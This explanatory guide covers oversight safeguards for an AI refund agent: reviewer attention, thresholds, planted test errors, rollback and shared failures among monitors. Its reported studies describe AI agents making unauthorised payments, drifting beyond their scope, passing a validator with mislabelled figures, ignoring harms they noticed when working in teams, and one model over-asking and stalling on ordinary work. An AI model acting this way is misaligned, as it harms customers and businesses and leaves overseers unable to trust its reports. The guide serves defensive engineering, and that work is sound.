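The policy made a big difference to the older model, especially with money. GPT-6 Astra was much more careful even without it, so the policy had less to prevent. These rates come from deliberately hard tasks and don't predict what happens in a shop. They also count bad outcomes, so a model could lower them by asking far too often. In its guidance for developers, OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask a question, and may stop when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and carry on.

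Even with the policy, the best model in the table made unauthorised transactions 4.3% of the time. The shop should welcome an agent that asks first, but the harness has to enforce the pause before a payment so that the agent can't skip it.

### Attention as a budget

Each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so unnecessary requests leave less for the ones that matter. In Turan's simulation, described earlier, the reviewer who tires after 25 actions is right only half the time by the 50th. More capacity helps but doesn't remove the problem. When she could do 50 reviews before tiring, reviewing everything let through 39% of the dangerous actions, while the best policy sent her 72% of all actions and let through 22% of the dangerous ones.

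The simulation probably overestimates reviewers' accuracy, because it assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes mistakes, whereas Anthropic's testers stopped only 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session.

The refund shop can do a similar calculation with its own figures. In the earlier sample of 200 refunds, ten scored below 0.90 and seven of those were wrong, while 60 scored below 0.97 and 19 were wrong. At 1,000 cases a day, a threshold of 0.90 would therefore send the reviewer 50 cases containing 35 errors, and a threshold of 0.97 would send her 300 cases containing 95. Suppose she catches 70% of errors (an invented figure) when she reviews 50 cases a day, but only 13.6% when she reviews 300.

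| Who reviews what | Reviews a day | Errors caught | Savings minus review costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, scores below 0.90 | 50 | 24.5 | $1,800 |
| One person, scores below 0.97 | 300 | 12.9 | −$200 |
| Six people, scores below 0.97 | 300 | 66.5 | $4,100 |

With one reviewer, the higher threshold means checking six times as many requests and catching about half as many errors. With six reviewers, the higher threshold is clearly better because each person still sees only 50 requests. The number of requests per person is the limit that matters, so the shop should set the threshold and staffing together.

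A better agent makes the reviewer's job harder in one respect, because errors become rare and the reviewer may stop expecting them. If the error rate falls tenfold, a reviewer may go days without seeing a wrong refund. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this kind of problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which the more a system does by itself, the less practice and awareness people have when they need to step in. Mitchell and colleagues apply her idea to agents. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice their own fatigue, and having them keep doing some of the work themselves. Their position paper doesn't test whether these measures help reviewers catch more errors.

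### Planting errors to test the reviewers

The shop can measure its catch rate by running a small version of what Anthropic's vendor did. The harness adds a fake, incorrect refund to the queue, records the reviewer's decision and then discards the refund, so no money moves even if the reviewer approves it.

The planted cases should copy the agent's real mistakes, such as a refund to the wrong account or a payment that covers three orders when the customer returned one item. If the planted cases are easier to spot than real errors, the measured catch rate will be too high. They should appear at random times so the shop can learn whether reviewers do worse at the end of a shift. They should also be rare, since a reviewer who sees one every ten minutes will be unusually alert.

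Planting two incorrect refunds a day gives 50 test cases in 25 working days. If the reviewers stop 35 of them, the catch rate is 70%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a useful reviewer from one who catches 13.6%, but too wide to rank two employees. The shop should tell staff that it plants refunds, but not which ones. A low catch rate is most useful as a reason to shorten the queue or improve the request screen. If people expect punishment, they will hide their mistakes. The shop can also plant correct refunds that look odd, to measure how often reviewers wrongly reject them.

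The same method works on automated reviewers. To test the reviewer for its always-on personal agents, OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra edit real transcripts from its employees' agents so that a permitted action became forbidden, for example by removing the user's permission. OpenAI made 30 such cases for each of six kinds of harm. It also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to see how often the reviewer would deny ordinary work. The reviewer did slightly worse when the user's permission was ambiguous, which fits what Yang and colleagues found.

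### Where the refund agent should pause

The refund agent needs no staff approval for its first four steps because it only reads and calculates during them. Asking staff to approve an order lookup would use attention they need later. If it's unclear what the customer wants or which order she means, the agent should ask her.

The checkpoint belongs between steps four and five, when the amount, the order and the card are fixed but the shop hasn't paid. The harness first runs its own checks, so that no reviewer spends time on an order number that software can reject. It then sends the case to a person if any of these applies:

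- the refund is above a fixed amount, such as $500
- the confidence score is below the threshold
- the current policy clauses conflict or don't cover the case
- the customer hasn't asked for a refund

With one reviewer, the shop should start with a threshold of about 0.90 and raise it only if tests with planted errors show that she can review more cases without missing more errors. Refunds she doesn't review go through after an hour's hold, so an employee who notices five refunds to the same card can still cancel them. For recalls and other batches, someone must approve the whole list before the first payment.

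Each customer's case should be a fresh run, so that a reviewer's approval of one late return isn't in the agent's history when the next customer writes. In OpenAI's tests of its personal agents, the share of runs with moderate breaches of scope rose from 8.6% to 19.7% when the number of tasks between the first and the last doubled from five to ten.

The message at step six can go out without approval, as long as the harness sends it only after the payment record confirms the refund. Even so, one reviewer at a threshold of 0.90 would catch only about 25 of the day's roughly 115 wrong refunds. About 80 score too high to reach her, and she would miss about ten of the 35 she reviews.

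## Combining the safeguards and testing whether they work

No single safeguard makes the refund agent dependable. A reviewer never sees the wrong refunds that get high confidence scores, and a confidence score can't correct an outdated policy page. The shop has to combine the safeguards, and it should build them in an order that lets each one rely on those before it.

### The order of building

A sensible order is:

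1. Limit permissions, so that the agent can refund only the customer's own orders and never more than $500.
2. Make actions reversible where possible, with backups and an hour's hold on every payment.
3. Ground the agent in the current policy, and check its tool calls against the order database.
4. Score each proposed refund.
5. Set the threshold from past cases.
6. Place the checkpoint before the payment, with enough reviewers for the queue.
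7. Log every run, and go through the log regularly.

Permissions come first because they work however badly the model behaves. Grounding comes before scoring because it changes which cases the agent gets wrong, so a threshold chosen before grounding would soon be out of date. The threshold determines how many cases reach the reviewers, so the shop needs to set it before planning their work. Reading the log can wait until the end, but recording has to start with the first run because the shop will use the recorded cases to choose its threshold.

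Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) give similar advice in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, based on their experience at Nubank, a digital bank. They say it is a common mistake to start with prompts and add infrastructure later, because the data and action layers outlast any particular model. At Nubank those layers include secure access to customer data, actions that are safe to repeat, and a record of every tool call. They report no comparison between starting with prompts and starting with infrastructure.

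### What backups and rollback can't undo

Backups should be set up early because the agent will make mistakes while developers are still building the other safeguards. PocketOS recovered its bookings because its host had kept additional copies. But a backup can recover only the data that the shop itself stores.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, distinguishes between reverting a stored fact, repairing a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world. It calls rollback the rarest capability and finds that undoing payments or deletions is rarer still. Rewinding an agent's conversation may not even restore the agent's own files. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which rewinding the chat failed to restore local state, but system checkpoints taken after turns that changed files did restore it.

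Once an $80 refund has reached a customer's card, the shop can only ask for it back or try to charge her again. Similarly, the shop can correct a message that said "your refund is on its way", but she may already have bought another kettle.

Rollback can also cause a second payment. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends $500 under a new reference number and then crashes. The software restores the agent to a point before the transfer, so it pays again. The model makes up a different reference number this time, so the bank treats the request as new. In the paper's test with a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without one. None of the 12 agent frameworks surveyed in the paper guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. The paper presents the problem mainly as a way to attack agents, but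 an ordinary crash is enough to cause it.

The harness's fixed key for each approved refund prevents this, as long as the key is stored where a restore can't erase it. Holding actions back is even safer. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites evidence that holding outside actions in a buffer and checking them before release reduced irreversible mistakes. The shop holds payments this way for an hour, and it can hold the closing message for the same hour.

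Even a perfect rollback leaves the cause of the error in place. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and judged that an independent reader could have found 74% of the faults by reading the evidence the agents ignored.

### A day with the safeguards in place

The figures for this day are invented for illustration. Without safeguards, 114 of the 1,000 cases go wrong. If each error costs $80, the total loss is $9,120.

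Grounding halves the errors to 57. This is optimistic, because even if retrieval, database checks and calculation in code removed every error at steps two, three and four, the three remaining steps, at 98% accuracy each, would still produce about 59 errors.

The threshold then sends 150 cases to review, 40 of them wrong. The other 850 go through without review, and 17 of those are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70% of the wrong cases stops 28 and misses 12, so the shop pays 29 wrong refunds in total.

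| Safeguards | Wrong refunds | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 114 | $9,120 | $0 | $9,120 |
| Grounding only | 57 | $4,560 | $0 | $4,560 |
| Grounding and review, 13.6% caught | 51.6 | $4,125 | $600 | $4,725 |
| Grounding and review, 70% caught | 29 | $2,320 | $600 | $2,920 |
| Grounding and review, all caught | 17 | $1,360 | $600 | $1,960 |

Review costs $600, and the 40 wrong refunds are worth $3,200, so the reviewer needs a catch rate of 18.75% to break even. At 13.6%, the catch rate of the testers in Anthropic's study, review costs $165 more than it saves.

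The break-even rate depends on how well the score concentrates errors in the queue. If the shop picked 150 cases at random, only eight or nine would be wrong, and a reviewer would have to catch about 88% of them to cover the cost. *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* reports a simulation with 1,000 clinical predictions, 222 of them wrong. Sending 235 of the 1,000 to reviewers who corrected 80% of the errors they saw left about 157 errors, compared with 180 when the 235 were picked at random. The paper's elaborate trust score did no better than plain confidence.

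A queue of 150 cases a day is also too long for one person. If a reviewer catches 70% of errors when she sees 50 cases a day, as assumed earlier, the shop would need three reviewers to maintain that rate.

### Why miss rates can't simply be multiplied

Suppose a verifier misses 20% of the wrong refunds and a reviewer misses 30%. Multiplying the two rates suggests that only 6% get past both. That figure is correct only if the errors the verifier misses are no harder for the reviewer to catch than the rest.

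Suppose last year's policy page is still in the index. The agent reads that opened headphones qualify for a refund and quotes the clause accurately. The verifier compares the quotation with the same page and finds a match. The reviewer sees the clause above the customer's refund request and approves it. All three miss the error because they rely on the same outdated page, and a third or fourth check against that page would probably miss it too.

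Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider, describes it for two protective barriers. If a shared cause defeats both with probability q_cc, and they otherwise fail independently with probabilities q₁ and q₂, then

chance that both fail = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂

If q₁ and q₂ are both 5%, their product is 0.25%. A shared cause that defeats both barriers in 2% of cases raises the probability that both fail to 2.2%, about nine times as high.

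The refund calculation also depends on this. If 20 of the 40 wrong refunds in the queue came from an outdated clause that the reviewer also saw, and she caught none of those, her catch rate would fall from 70% to 35% and the day's cost would rise from $2,920 to $4,040.

*FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) used questions about company filings to test what happens when an answer and the check on it rely on the same wrong evidence. Changing one figure in the evidence cut the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small model, from 50% to zero. Its repeated answers still agreed about as often as before, so a confidence score based on agreement would have given no warning. Checking the answers against the altered evidence caught 35% of the errors, while checking them against the original passage caught 77%. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, a reasoning model, the rates were 68% and 90%. A real checker would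 first have to find a correct source, and Rajpurohit and colleagues present these results as an upper bound.

Their own assistant showed the same weakness. When asked about NVIDIA's revenue, it gave sample figures for AMD under NVIDIA's name. The answer passed validation because the validator checked only that the numbers matched the assistant's notes.

Checks that work differently share fewer errors. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this on 560 agent actions that a safeguard should have blocked. Two language model judges each missed 10.5%. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. A set of 174 fixed text rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one judge, about the rate expected if their errors were independent.

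Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. By this measure the two judges were worth about 1.3 layers, and the rules with one judge about 2.1. A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added. Extra rules for cloud software cut the rule layer's misses by 20% but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through.

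The rules had an advantage because their developers had tuned or patched them on two of the three collections of actions. On the third, the rules missed 53%. Some of the overlap between judges also came from cases that are hard for any judge. Yang couldn't determine how much, but the shop loses its $80 whatever the cause of the overlap.

Using different models helps, but probably not enough. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites an experiment in which two copies of one model worked in sequence, and both failed on 90% of the tasks where either failed. Switching to a different model made the failures less correlated. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programs that people wrote separately failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A replication with 48 programs written by AI coding agents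 also found substantial shared failure.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. The errors of three leading models used as verifiers overlapped by only 16% to 21%, though this doesn't establish that the errors were independent. If overlap means the errors both verifiers make as a percentage of the errors either makes, two independent verifiers that were each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by only about 5%.

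For the shop, a fixed rule that compares the order date with the dates on the clause is more useful than a second model that reads the same clause. The review screen should also take its policy text from the approved source, not the agent's history.

### Agents that leave the checking to each other

Adding agents can also reduce how much checking gets done. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to one agent and to a team of nine, with a project manager and eight coders running on the same Claude model. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 a patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose which target to miss.

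With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, so a small gap on one task is weak evidence of a small gap on another.

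To find the cause, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. In the sepsis job, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams across all models. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. Agents in teams mostly kept to their own part of the program, even when they saw that the result was harmful. This explanation fitted the recommender less well.

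Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. But most of the teams came close to the single agent's level when the manager first wrote down the safety requirements and one coder was responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file.

All the models were Claude models, and a refund agent with a verifier and a reviewer differs from a team of coders. Still, the shop could easily end up with a verifier that checks only the quotation and a reviewer who assumes the verifier checked everything else. One employee should be responsible for whether refunds are right, with authority to change the policy index, the harness and the review screen.

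### A sales assistant tested on simulated quotes

Liu and Du (2026), in *LoMASA*, describe an assistant that combines several of these safeguards. It handles price quotes between businesses and runs on a single desktop computer. Each decision goes through up to five stages:

1. A model turns the customer's message into a structured change, such as a new quantity.
2. Ordinary software recalculates the price and margin. If the margin is below 5% or the discount above 8%, the case goes to a manager, whatever the models output.
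3. A model with 35 billion parameters chooses whether to commit, commit with conditions or hold, and whether to escalate. Its confidence comes from the probabilities it assigns to the options. It needs at least 0.739 on the first question and 0.619 on the second to decide alone.
4. If it falls short, a 27-billion-parameter model reasons at more length, and decides if its own confidence is at least 0.997.
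5. Otherwise the salesperson decides.

Liu and Du set the thresholds on 300 simulated negotiations, choosing the lowest thresholds that kept the error rate among accepted decisions to 10%. They then tested the system on another 500 negotiations, with 1,512 decisions in total. The costs came from a supply-chain game and the orders from public sales data, and no real customers, salespeople or managers took part.

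The hard rules sent 42.5% of decisions to the manager. The system settled 38.0% by itself and left 19.5% to the salesperson. On the decisions it settled, its choice to commit or hold was right 89.4% of the time, the same rate as a program that only applied the pricing rules. Fewer of its commitments fell below the minimum margin the next day (15, against 26 for the program), but it escalated more decisions. Among all the decisions that no hard rule settled, it escalated 90 to the manager unnecessarily and missed 15 of the 49 risky cases.

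The second model made only 1.5% of the commitment decisions, so it had little effect. The option probabilities were more useful, with a calibration error of 0.016, compared with 0.125 when the same model stated its confidence in words. The refund agent could get a confidence score the same way if it chose from a fixed form, but it would need a stricter target than a 10% error rate.

### Results with real customers

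Nubank tested five support agents on live customers. Its card delivery agent looks up where a customer's new card is and can send a replacement. The share of cases resolved without a person was 29 percentage points higher than with an earlier version that could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer. Customer satisfaction, scored right after the conversation, was 37 points higher but still 10 points below the score for expert staff. The agent that handles overdue debt scored 23.6 points below expert staff.

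These are large gains, but some of them come from giving the agent tools that the earlier version lacked. All the authors worked at Nubank. The published results don't include how often an agent took a wrong action, such as sending a card to an old address. Customer satisfaction isn't a reliable measure of these errors, because a customer who gets a refund she wasn't owed will probably be pleased.

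A randomised experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, gives a better picture of handovers. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 647 customer service workers there in August 2024. About half supervised an AI agent on standard requests while handling the other chats themselves, and the rest worked without the agent. The agent handled 11,069 chats and finished 35% of them without a handover. Software passed 44% to workers because the request was beyond the agent and 9% because the customer was frustrated. Workers took over the remaining 12% on their own initiative.

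On standard requests, chats became 16.8% shorter and customers were no more likely to return with the same problem, but ratings fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale. When workers took over after the agent had reached its limits, they restored normal quality, although the chats took longer. When they took over after the customer was already frustrated, ratings fell by 0.93 points and repeat contacts rose by 6 percentage points. Workers also made less effort in those chats, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions.

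The comparison between types of handover relies on matching similar chats, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. A 2024 agent probably needed more help than a current one. Even so, when the refund agent finds that the policy doesn't cover a case, it should hand the case over immediately, before the customer has explained her problem three times.

### Replaying bad cases and repeating runs

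Every wrong refund that the shop discovers should become a test case. The shop saves the customer's message, the order record and the policy pages as they were that day, then runs the case through all the safeguards with a simulated payment tool. Without the saved records, the test would fail for the wrong reason, since the live database now lists the order as refunded. The results should show which safeguard stopped each error, because an error that only the last reviewer caught was a near miss. The test set should also include correct refunds that look odd, because otherwise a system that blocked everything would pass.

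Replays can predict live results. In *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a redesigned assistant offered to connect users to a person less often, both in replayed conversations and with live users, where such offers fell from 9.56% of responses to 2.49%. But the share of users who reached a person hardly changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%, so counting only the offers would have wrongly suggested a saving in staff.

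The shop should run each case several times. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that success across repeated trials often matters most. Newer models still need this repeated testing. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) cites a study of 18 months of model releases in which higher accuracy brought only modest gains in consistency.

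Repeated runs can also help the shop choose a remedy. Suppose the agent is right in 98% of runs and the shop runs every case five times. About 90% of cases will be right all five times if errors fall at random, compared with 98% if the same cases fail every time. Random errors produce disagreement between runs, which a confidence score can pick up. Errors that recur in every run need better documents or a new rule.

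To look for shared causes, the shop can put an outdated clause into a copy of the policy index and see whether anything stops the resulting refunds. It should also give every safeguard the same set of wrong refunds, including those an earlier check would normally stop. It should then use the share that all of them miss as the combined miss rate, rather than multiplying their separate miss rates.

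### Coverage, remaining errors and recalibration

The shop should always report coverage together with the error rate of the cases the agent handles alone. In the illustration, coverage is 85% and the error rate is 17 in 850, or 2%. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* reports both for a simulated triage. When the agent kept only cases where its diagnosis was highly consistent, it got 98.9% of them right, but these were only 49.4% of all cases, and doctors would still have had to handle the rest.

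Nobody reviews the refunds above the threshold, so the shop can measure their error rate only by auditing a random sample. If it checks 200 and finds four wrong, the true rate is probably between 0.6% and 5%. The shop could notice a serious problem from a sample this size, but it would need a larger one to confirm a small improvement.

A new model can make all these measurements obsolete. When Nubank moved an agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the agent stopped looking up customer data before replying, because the prompt didn't explicitly require it. Adding one instruction fixed this. Nubank runs its full set of tests before any such change.

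The model can also change without notice. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one of the judges but received Opus 4.8 in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only trace was a field that recorded which model had answered. The shop should log that field for every call and run the tests whenever it changes.

Nubank starts new versions on 1% to 5% of its traffic. For the shop, 1% is ten cases a day, which would produce about two wrong refunds a week at the 2.9% error rate from the illustration. A worse version could therefore run for a long time before anyone noticed. The shop could find out sooner by having the new version propose refunds for all 1,000 cases without paying any, and examining the cases where its proposal differs from the current version's decision.

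A change to the policy needs the same care. If the return period falls from 30 days to 14, the right answer changes for some of the saved cases, and the shop has to correct those answers before it runs the cases again. The old confidence threshold may no longer fit, so until staff have labelled a new sample, the shop can have a person review every refund request that depends on the changed clause.
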